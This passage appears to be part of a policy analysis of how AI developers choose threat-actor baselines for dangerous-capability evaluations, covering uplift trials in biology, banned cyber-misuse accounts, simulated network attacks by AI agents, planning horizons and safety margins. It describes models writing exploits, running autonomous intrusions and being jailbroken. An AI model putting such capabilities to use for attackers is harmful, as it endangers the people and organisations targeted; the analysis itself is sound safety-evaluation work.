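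Zhang's attributes leave out motive. Two groups with identical codes might differ in whether they want mass casualties, accept a high risk of arrest or keep going after repeated failures. These differences strongly affect how often such groups try, but hardly change what a model can do for them.

### How a developer could shorten its list

A developer that chooses its own profiles can remove one when the test for it becomes difficult. In May 2025, Anthropic shortened the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop, though this does not show a bad motive. The company excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas before it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence.

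Anthropic argued that the biological risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, although a single insider who published the weights would also give large numbers of people access. Because Anthropic recorded the change and its reasons, outsiders can examine both.

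Zhang proposes a system of audits to make such changes visible. A developer would describe its actors in its safety policy under all six attributes, and independent auditors would check the descriptions. For each new model, the auditors would check whether the developer had tested it against those actors. They would also publish the descriptions and results in a register that shows which kinds of actor nobody has tested against. Zhang models this system on the certification of companies' quality-management systems and on the registers in which economists record their plans before an experiment.

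These audits would catch a developer that used weaker testers than it had promised, but they would be less effective against one that promised to test only weak actors, since its descriptions could be complete and its tests could follow them exactly. A regulator or an industry body could address this by setting a minimum list of actors. Developers could add actors freely but would need to publish evidence before removing one.

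### Acting on several verdicts

Adding profiles makes each one harder to test well, so evaluators have to trade the number of profiles against the reliability of each result. If an evaluator divides 300 volunteers among six profiles, each with an assisted group and a comparison group, every group has only 25 people, half the number needed to detect even the large gain of the eight-week novice in the earlier example. Six separate tests at the usual 5% significance level also have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and the model adds nothing.

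The developer must then decide what to do when the verdicts differ. One option is to add up the harm across all the actors. The figures below are invented and assume that the model doesn't change how often people try to cause harm.

| Actor | Attempts per year | Added chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.5 points | 10 | 10 |
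| Lone specialists | 10 | 4 points | 100 | 40 |
| Well-funded teams | 0.1 | 10 points | 10,000 | 100 |

The teams account for two-thirds of the harm if one of them attempts an attack every ten years. If one does so every hundred years, they account for only 10 deaths a year, the same as the novices, and the lone specialists become the main concern. The historical record is too short to tell these rates apart, so the total would depend largely on a guess about how often teams attempt attacks.

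Another option is to let the strictest verdict decide. This avoids the guess, but in practice a single actor then determines every outcome, and people still have to argue about which actors are credible enough to list.

For a hosted model, a developer can often avoid both problems by matching its safeguards to the verdicts. If only novices gain, filters that are hard to bypass may be enough. If well-funded teams gain too, the developer may also need to check users' identities and protect the weights against much more capable thieves. Anthropic recommends a similar approach for the whole industry, with safeguards against individuals and small teams for known weapons. For novel weapons, it recommends safeguards that well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat, with security close to the level RAND designed against its fourth tier.

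Anthropic's plans for itself differ less between the two thresholds. If a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, the company promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy proposals with governments. It doesn't promise to meet the higher security standard unilaterally. A separate verdict for a stronger actor is therefore less useful than it appears, because Anthropic has committed to only part of the response it thinks is needed.

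Developers of open-weight models cannot match safeguards to actors, since every actor can download the same files. They can publish a verdict for each actor profile, but they still have to make a single release decision, which they cannot reverse. A serious warning for any credible actor should therefore be enough to delay the release until further testing resolves the warning.

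## What trials and misuse records show about who gains

Separate verdicts for novices, skilled people and organised groups are useful only if a model helps them by different amounts. Researchers know most about novices, who are the easiest to recruit for studies. They know less about skilled people and have learned almost nothing about organised groups from controlled trials.

"Who gains most" can also mean two things: whose performance improves most, or who gets furthest with a model's help.

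### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on physical work. It reports a randomised trial held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Half could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

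The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that does not cause disease. The organisers set objectives but gave no instructions, and the volunteers had to pick out what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant materials.

The main measure was whether a volunteer completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 volunteers with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

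There were too few successes to estimate the true effect with any precision. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The models might have hindered people, made no difference or more than doubled their chances of success.

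Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial with the usual 80% chance would need about 400 people per group.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The result suggests that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They argue that this probably rules out an average effect above 2.6. That is reasonable for mid-2025 models and volunteers like these, although the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. But the interval includes both no benefit and a 2.5-fold increase in the chance of success, which most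 people would call large.

The trial is evidence against an effect on the whole sequence as large as the one Hong and colleagues had planned for. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them, which was also too optimistic.

The volunteers with models did make more progress along the way. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Because the trial lasted only eight weeks, we can't tell whether some would have finished with more time or got stuck at the same late steps as everyone else.

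The trial tested an unusual kind of novice, one with a fully equipped laboratory but no helpers and only 156 hours to work. A real novice would have to obtain the equipment and materials, a step the trial left out, but could study at night and ask other people for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

Even a much larger effect might not raise the overall danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the trial were to show that models made novices five times as successful.

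### Novices with written problems

Novices gained much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers. (Its lead author, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, is not the Zhang who wrote the threat-actor taxonomy.) Participants worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant biology problems, using several mid-2025 models or the internet alone. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

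The researchers report that the novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as an odds ratio, and describing an odds ratio as "times more accurate" makes the improvement sound somewhat larger than it was. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while expert virologists without AI scored 22%. Novices with models also outscored unaided experts on a test about human pathogens (41% to 31%), but scored lower on one about molecular biology (25% to 33%). A novice with a model can therefore outscore an unaided expert on some written problems, but because none of the experts used AI, these results don't show which group would gain more from a model.

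The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult it. An actor more skilled at using AI could therefore gain more than these participants did, without knowing more biology.

The models gave no measurable advantage in one long virology exercise, where the group with models scored 53% and the internet group 58%. The organisers had given everyone the published paper that described the method, so nobody had to find it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result, though they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If they are right, including a single document in the counterfactual baseline was enough to remove the gain.

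Only 57 people took part, and ten of them answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions. These ten worked with models on some tasks and without them on others, which controls for differences in ability, but the result still depends on very few people. The participants were novices in biology, but some had experience testing models or writing prompts.

### Why the written and physical results differ

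Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the roughly 3.5-fold gain in accuracy on written problems is above the top of the interval that Hong and colleagues give for a typical laboratory task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, compares the two results and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

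A written question already contains some of the expertise needed to answer it. An expert has identified the problem, chosen the relevant details and put them in the right technical terms, so a novice can paste the question into a chatbot. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, guess which details matter and describe them. A beginner may not know that there is anything to ask about when looking at a dish of cells that an experienced biologist would quickly see are unhealthy.

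Physical work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Volunteers in both groups of the study by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment without contaminating it. Over the weeks, volunteers with models came to see them as less useful, while volunteers without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

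Mistakes also do more damage in the laboratory than on a test, because one wrong reagent can spoil several days' work and everything that depended on it. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Volunteers with models placed their first orders sooner than the others, but were no more likely to order the right things.

Another possibility is that the volunteers used the models badly. About 40% never uploaded a photograph, although the models could analyse images. However, heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so simply encouraging more use might not help. Hong and colleagues think both explanations may be true, so tests may overestimate how much models help untrained people, and their own trial may underestimate what a more practised novice could achieve.

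The choice of threat baseline depends a great deal on which explanation accounts for more of the gap. If the main obstacle is a lack of hands-on skill, it will probably weaken slowly. If the main obstacle is poor use of AI, it could disappear within a year or two as people get used to the tools, or sooner if someone builds an AI laboratory assistant that watches through a camera and points out errors.

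### Trials with newer models and trained biologists

No public laboratory trial appears to have used a 2026 model, and none appears to have measured how much AI helps experts with laboratory work. The closest evidence comes from written exercises that Anthropic ran before releasing its Mythos models. The table gives the results of four of them, two from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview and two from its June report on Mythos 5.

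| Exercise | Participants using the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a protocol for recovering a known virus (Mythos Preview) | 12 biologists with doctoral-level training | An average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18 |
| Plan a catastrophic biological scenario (Mythos Preview) | 10 biologists with doctoral-level training | No plan that graders thought both owed much to the model and was likely to succeed |
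| Plan a defence against an engineered crop disease (Mythos 5) | 6 biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Plan a catastrophic biological scenario (Mythos 5) | 5 non-expert teams of three | Moderate to high gains by the teams' own account, but critical gaps in every plan |

In the first exercise, biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a group of six with only the internet. But any one of the 18 critical errors would have ruined the procedure, and even the best protocol contained two. Access to the model therefore didn't change the chance of success, though it substantially reduced the number of errors still to be fixed. An actor with a knowledgeable colleague to check the protocol might be much closer to success than one without.

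The groups were too small to support fine comparisons. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, while an earlier group using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model may not have been worse, since the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and each group had only ten people. The same noise affects the apparent improvement with Mythos Preview.

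The crop-disease exercise is the most direct evidence that a model can make up for missing expertise. Two of the specialists were world-leading experts on the disease or on resistance to it, and Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out their advantage. That may be true, but with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five even if specialist knowledge made no difference. Every team also used the model, so nobody knows how far behind the generalists would have been without it.

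The teams produced their plans in 16 hours with AI. Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken the teams an average of 72.5 working days without it. If this estimate is even roughly right, trained people may gain more in speed than in the quality of their best work. Most uplift trials set a deadline and count successes, so they could miss much of the gain in speed.

Anthropic's expert testers seem to disagree about whether a model is more useful to people who know more. Several who tested Mythos Preview said that it helped most where the user knew least, while the chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it did more for people with more expertise. These findings can both be right, because the Mythos Preview testers were already specialists and the fields they knew least would mostly have been ones next to their own. A virologist may need a lot of help with aerosols but know enough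 science to ask sensible questions and reject foolish answers. One tester suggested another explanation, that people find a model most impressive in fields where they can't recognise its mistakes.

In biology, current models may therefore give the most help to a person with solid scientific training who is working slightly outside their speciality. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. But developers set their thresholds mainly for people with basic training and for well-resourced teams, so such a person working alone could be covered by neither.

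By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons, but not as a substitute for rare experts. The first part of this judgement goes further than the laboratory evidence, which covers only older models. It is a sensible precaution, because waiting for a trial could allow serious harm.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse

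Trials show what volunteers can do when an organiser gives them a task, while records of misuse show what real offenders ask for. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's analysts compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques.

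Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to write malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The least skilled used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that the number of techniques an attacker uses is no longer a good indicator of skill, because AI can carry out difficult steps for a beginner.

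Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the score is the sum of ratings for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The ratings are added rather than multiplied so that an account can still attract attention when one of them is missing or unclear. The score therefore measures how worrying an account looks and does not show whether its attacks worked.

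Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill can account for about 8% of the variation in the rest. The people with the highest scores differed from others mainly in what they asked for, such as help with stealing passwords from a network they had already entered. The most dangerous also built software that let the model link many steps together. The group behind an AI-run espionage campaign in 2025 received the maximum score, although it used only 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

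These results make sense if AI reduces the importance of hacking skill and increases the importance of skill in directing AI. But the sample can't establish that, because it contains only people who used one company's models and got caught. Careful professionals may have avoided detection or used open-weight models on their own computers. Anthropic also included only banned accounts with enough recorded activity to analyse, which would tend to exclude people who asked for little help. If the best hackers are missing, the "most skilled" group will look more like the beginners than it should.

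Better detection could also explain the rise from 33% to 56%, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. With an unchanged mix of offenders, the same rise would appear if Anthropic became about two and a half times as good at finding and documenting high-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. The company saw more requests for work inside networks in the second half of the year, which suggests that behaviour changed too. But the shift was small, and the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves.

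The records also have no comparison group. A beginner who used 16 techniques with Claude might have managed 3 without it, or 12 with free tools from the internet. An evaluator can use the records to decide which tasks to test and which kinds of people to recruit, but not to estimate uplift.

### Who the simulated network attacks represent

In the simulated attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model receives a goal and a set of tools and works through the network without a human attacker. The Last Ones is the 32-step simulation that Kimi K3 later failed in nine of ten attempts. According to AISI, the most recent version of Mythos Preview that it tested completed this simulation in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

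The Decoder reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI takes the change as a sign that a model's abilities can jump between releases. But with only ten attempts per version, a difference that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good.

The networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* also quotes AISI as saying that the model was "explicitly directed and given network access". The test therefore represents an actor who has already broken into a poorly protected organisation, can set up an AI agent and can afford to run it for a long time. The actor does not need to know how to carry out the rest of the attack. In 2026 that actor would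 also have needed access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from public release.

A beginner could gain a great deal from such a model. If someone with no hacking skill somehow got into a network like this one, the model might raise their chance of taking it over from almost nothing to 60%. An expert's chance would rise much less, if at all, because a human expert could already do the same work in about 20 hours.

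Organised groups could gain in a different way, by attacking many networks at once. Suppose a skilled hacker takes over two such networks in a 40-hour week. A group that already had a way into fifty networks could run a model on all of them at the same time and expect to take over about thirty. In an uplift trial that gave each participant one network, the beginner would gain far more than the group. On a measure of total harm, which also counts the number of attempts, the group could gain far more than the beginner.

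AISI's results provide much less evidence about well-defended targets. A bank's security staff might notice an intruder and cut off its access, and an experienced attacker would be better at avoiding detection. Skill could therefore matter more on such networks than in the simulation. AISI would need to include active defenders and human participants to test this.

### Which view each finding favours

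The laboratory trial is the strongest evidence for planning around the likely actor. Novices with good models and free use of a laboratory still mostly failed, as expected if practical obstacles hold amateurs back. But they used mid-2025 models, so a developer that wants to rely on the trial in late 2026 should explain why newer models would not have changed the result.

The written trial supports the worst-credible approach to elicitation, because participants got less out of the models than the models could produce alone. It also includes one of the best examples for the marginal approach, an exercise in which a published paper seems to have removed the gain. Supporters of separate profiles can point to Anthropic's exercises with trained biologists, where the size of the benefit seems to depend on what the user already knows and on what counts as success.

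In cybersecurity, the banned accounts show that ordinary offenders already use AI, which is a reason to include them in any baseline. The simulated attacks show that evaluators should not assume their own skill will keep limiting these offenders. Developers should therefore treat a beginner with a capable agent as a serious cyber actor now. In biology, the case for testing trained individuals first is stronger, since they can already do much of the laboratory work that stopped the novices.

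### An experiment that could separate the views

These studies differ in their tasks, models, deadlines and participants, so nobody can tell which difference produced which result. A better study would give the same tasks to people with different levels of skill, and vary their deadlines and the models they can use.

| What varies | Possible groups |
|---|---|
| Skill in the field | Novices; recent graduates; experienced specialists |
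| Time | One week; eight weeks |
| Model access | No AI; the best open-weight model; the newest model |

The main quantity of interest would be the difference between two gains:

(specialists' success with the model − specialists' success without it) − (novices' success with the model − novices' success without it)

A positive result means specialists gain more in percentage points. Researchers should publish the ratios too. The tasks need to be hard enough that unaided specialists often fail, or novices would appear to gain more simply because they started lower.

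The four views lead to different predictions.

| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Gains grow with skill and with time | Worst-credible actor |
| Novices stay stuck on practical steps, even with eight weeks and the newest model | Likely actor |
| The newest model adds little to what people can do with the open-weight one | Marginal approach |
| The group that gains most changes from task to task | Separate profiles |

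More than one of these could turn out to be true. For example, novices might still be unable to complete the laboratory work while specialists gained more each month. In that case, a developer could not conclude from a trial with novices that specialists gain little.

The full design has 18 groups, and a difference between two groups' gains is much harder to detect than the gains themselves. Suppose a model raises novices' success from 10% to 30% and specialists' from 50% to 60%. Researchers would need about 120 people to detect the novices' gain, but about 2,500 to show that it was larger than the specialists'. That is 16 times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

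The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by one of its co-authors (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out during that time. Adding another model to such a trial is fairly easy because most of the costs are fixed. Adding expert teams is much harder because they are difficult to recruit, their research has no obvious measure of success, and dangerous topics need closer oversight. METR recommends starting pilot studies with experts now.

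Researchers could use fewer participants if they recorded each step a person completes, the time taken and the errors made, instead of only counting people who finish. They could also pair some participants with an AI specialist, as Anthropic did. If novices with a specialist's help did much better than novices alone, poor use of AI would be the main obstacle, and developers could expect it to shrink. If the help made little difference, a lack of hands-on skill would be the more likely obstacle.

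A cyber version would be cheaper and quicker, so it makes sense to run it first. Participants could attack copies of the same simulated network in a few days, without a laboratory or dangerous materials, and software would record exactly how far they got. Some copies could have active defenders. Researchers could also have some participants work in teams and attack several networks at once, which would give the first controlled evidence on what organised groups gain.

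## How far ahead to plan and what a wrong guess costs

A trial shows what people could do with one model during the trial, so a developer has to decide how long to rely on the result. Some evaluators want the threat baseline to describe the worst credible case over many years. Others want it to describe the expected case until the next review, when the developer can revise its decision. The choice depends largely on whether the developer will still control the model at that review.

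### What the planning horizon has to cover

A developer can build the planning horizon from four lengths of time:

- W, the wait between the test and the release
- S, the time the model stays in service before the developer could withdraw it
- A, the time an attacker needs to finish an attack after last using the model
- D, the time defenders need after the release to make the attack unworkable

horizon = W + min(S + A, D)

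The formula uses the smaller of S + A and D because the danger ends when the last attacker finishes or when defences catch up, whichever comes first.

Suppose a developer tests a hosted model one month before release and again six months after it, and defenders would need two years. Zhang's figures for terrorist plots suggest 20 days as a short value for A and 286 days as a long one. The horizon is just under eight months with a 20-day plot and about 16 months with a 286-day plot, although in the longer case the attacker loses access to the model after the first seven months.

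For an open-weight model, S has no end, so the danger lasts until defenders can fully block the attack. In this example, the horizon would be 25 months, or unlimited if defenders could never fully block the attack. The same is true of a hosted model if someone steals the weights.

Developers of hosted models can promise to withdraw a model after release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) said that if the company could not adequately protect a model that needed stronger safeguards, it would withdraw the model and substitute a weaker one. Developers of open weights can only delay a release, because nobody can reverse it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai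 planned to use the time for testing and for strengthening its controls, though two weeks is a short time for that work.

Defenders' time is the hardest of the four to estimate. For software, it includes finding a flaw, writing a fix and getting users to install it. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

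That secrecy now gives less protection, because models can work out the flaw from the fix. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Working from 21 other fixes without access to the source code, it also built eight exploits that gave full control of a Windows computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar result from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, which anyone can now download. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

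People disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, thinks a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated and argues that attackers move faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since a large technology company can deploy a new defence long before a hospital with old equipment does. An evaluator should therefore set D by the slowest defender that the attacker would plausibly target.

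### What people can still draw out of a fixed model

A verdict can go out of date in two ways. People get better at using the tested model, which makes it more dangerous than its score suggested. Developers also release newer models, which change what else an attacker could use. Mozilla experienced both within a few months, and it attributes its success in finding security flaws to more capable models and to better techniques for steering them, running them at scale and filtering the results.

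*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much people can improve a model that has already been trained. It expressed the benefit of each technique as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques it reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any further training they required usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

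Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers build many of the same techniques into their models before release, so outsiders may gain less by applying them.

A recent case suggests that the remaining gains can be large. In *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and that every improvement came from further training. Scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled within about two months. Z.ai adds that this ability "developed faster than we expected".

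This is Z.ai's own account of its product, and few criminals could match the company's training operation. The account is more relevant to a worst-credible actor, such as the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. Less capable actors can also benefit if someone else does the training and publishes the result, as Z.ai did.

Better software around a model can improve its performance without any training, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. But evaluators cannot derive a monthly rate for planning from a few large jumps. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic used calendar time to track improvements in elicitation methods because it had no more precise way to estimate their effect.

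### What newer models will offer

Evaluators know more about how fast models are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI does not know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

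Tasks become 2.8 times as long over a year if their length doubles every eight months, and 5.9 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. These two estimates, made three months apart, would therefore lead to very different annual plans. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's warning that the data do not show how the pace will change, when models will reach particular thresholds or how they will perform against defended company networks.

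These doubling times describe progress across successive models, so they are the wrong growth rate for any single model. A developer that applied the 4.7-month figure to its own released model would be counting its rivals' future progress as capability that users could get from that model.

Planning also depends on how soon similar abilities will be available without safeguards. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The table shows its estimate alongside estimates for cyber tasks.

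| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A general index built from many benchmarks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a lenient test. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

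A rough check supports the longer figure. The average gap was eight points on the index (90% interval 7 to 11), and Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the leading score rises eight points in about seven months, and the 90% interval converts to a range of six to just over nine months.

The true lag may be longer still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones, and that closed developers don't release some of their best models. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some companies run the open models they host badly, which lowers the models' scores on private tests and makes the gap look larger than it is.

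AISI considers its result on simulated networks weaker evidence than its result on narrow tasks, because it used fewer simulations. When leading models are improving quickly, even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

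AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If open models catch up after six months and defenders need two years, restrictions on a hosted model will give them only a quarter of the time they need. The lag could also change. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps of April 2026. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If those months are counted back from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 matches closed models from early 2026, before the April jumps.

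Better elicitation makes a model more useful to an attacker, while newer models make the attacker less dependent on it, so the two can shift an evaluation's verdict in opposite directions. An evaluator who plans further ahead should account for both. Otherwise, they will be assuming that the attacker has become much better at using an old model but has no access to newer ones.

### Safety margins and retesting

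A safety margin is the distance that a developer requires between a model's test result and the capability threshold. The wider the margin, the longer the developer can wait before testing again. If ability doubles every d months, a model with score s will reach threshold T after

months = d × log₂(T ÷ s)

Suppose the threshold is completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours, and the tested model can complete eight-hour tasks. The doubling times for elicitation below are invented because no reliable figures exist.

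| What improves | Doubling time | Time until it reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation of the tested model, slow case | 12 months | 15.9 months |
| Elicitation of the tested model, fast case | 6 months | 7.9 months |
| Newer models, at AISI's November 2025 rate | 8 months | 10.6 months |
| Newer models, at AISI's February 2026 rate | 4.7 months | 6.2 months |

In the fast case, the developer cannot wait the full 7.9 months. If the new test takes a month and stronger safeguards take another two, the developer has to start testing by the end of the fifth month. Starting after six months would leave the model above the threshold without those safeguards for about a month.

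The calculation is sensitive to errors in the first test. If the evaluators missed some ability and the model could already complete 12-hour tasks, the margin would last 4.4 months instead of 7.9.

Open-weight models need a much wider margin. To stay below the threshold for two years, a model would have to start at five hours in the slow case and 75 minutes in the fast one. Gains from a fixed model probably level off, but if they continued forever, no margin would be enough. A developer can try to measure the ceiling before release by training the model further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and so rely less on a forecast.

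Anthropic has repeatedly changed how it sets buffers and testing intervals. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped a sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. At the same time, it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because frequent tests had left its staff too little time for thorough ones.

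The May 2025 version required a preliminary assessment to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through full testing. Either of two conditions was enough:

- a fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning that the model performed as if Anthropic had trained the earlier one with four times as much computation;
- six months' worth of further training and other elicitation methods.

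Anthropic aimed to finish the full tests within about a month, so a result could be about seven months old before a new one replaced it. Evaluators also had to leave a safety margin in case someone modified or stole the model in the months after testing. They had to forecast informally how much scores would rise before the next round. If a model scored just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

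The current version contains neither condition. Instead, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The information in a Risk Report can be 30 days old when the report is published, so it too can be about seven months old by the time the next report appears.

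Neither trigger for a separate analysis covers a sudden discovery that makes an existing public model more dangerous. Anthropic would probably learn of some of these discoveries by monitoring for jailbreaks, but the policy would let it wait until the next regular report to publish an assessment. Each report must present evaluations of the models it covers, though the policy does not explicitly require Anthropic to rerun those evaluations.

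A margin also protects only if the developer acts before it runs out. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. Its current commitments to delay are much narrower, so outsiders have more reason to ask what the company will do when a retest goes badly.

### When a strict baseline is worth its cost

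A developer can make two errors in choosing a baseline. If it plans for a strong actor who never appears, it wastes money on testing and denies useful help to legitimate users. If it plans for a weak actor and a strong one attacks, people may die. Let C be the extra cost of the strict baseline, L the loss it would prevent if the strong actor acted, and p the chance that this happens within the horizon. The strict baseline is worth adopting when

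pL > C

If L is 1,000 times C, the break-even value of p is 0.1%. By paying C, the developer would avoid an expected loss of 10C if p is 1%, but an expected loss of only 0.1C if p is 0.01%.

L includes only the damage that the strict baseline would prevent, so it is smaller than the total damage from an attack. If the resulting safeguards would stop one attack in ten, L falls to 100C and the break-even chance rises to 1%. The same thing happens if nine in ten attackers would switch to another model.

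The length of the horizon affects p. Suppose the strong actor has a 0.05% chance of acting in any year, and the strict baseline costs C once, upfront, mainly for extra testing.

| Model | Time during which it could help the actor | p | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with a review after six months | 6 months | 0.025% | 0.25C |
| Open-weight, until better free models replace it after a year | 1 year | 0.05% | 0.5C |
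| Open-weight, still useful after ten years | 10 years | 0.5% | 5C |

The strict baseline is worth adopting only in the last case. This supports planning only as far ahead as the next review for hosted models, provided the developer actually holds the review and would withdraw the model if necessary. The result could change if most of the cost, C, came from monthly restrictions on users, because a shorter horizon would then reduce C as well as p.

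A developer that releases open weights might claim that its model belongs in the one-year row because newer models will soon make it obsolete. That may be true, but the developer would be relying on someone else to release a more dangerous model.

### Choosing when nobody knows the probability

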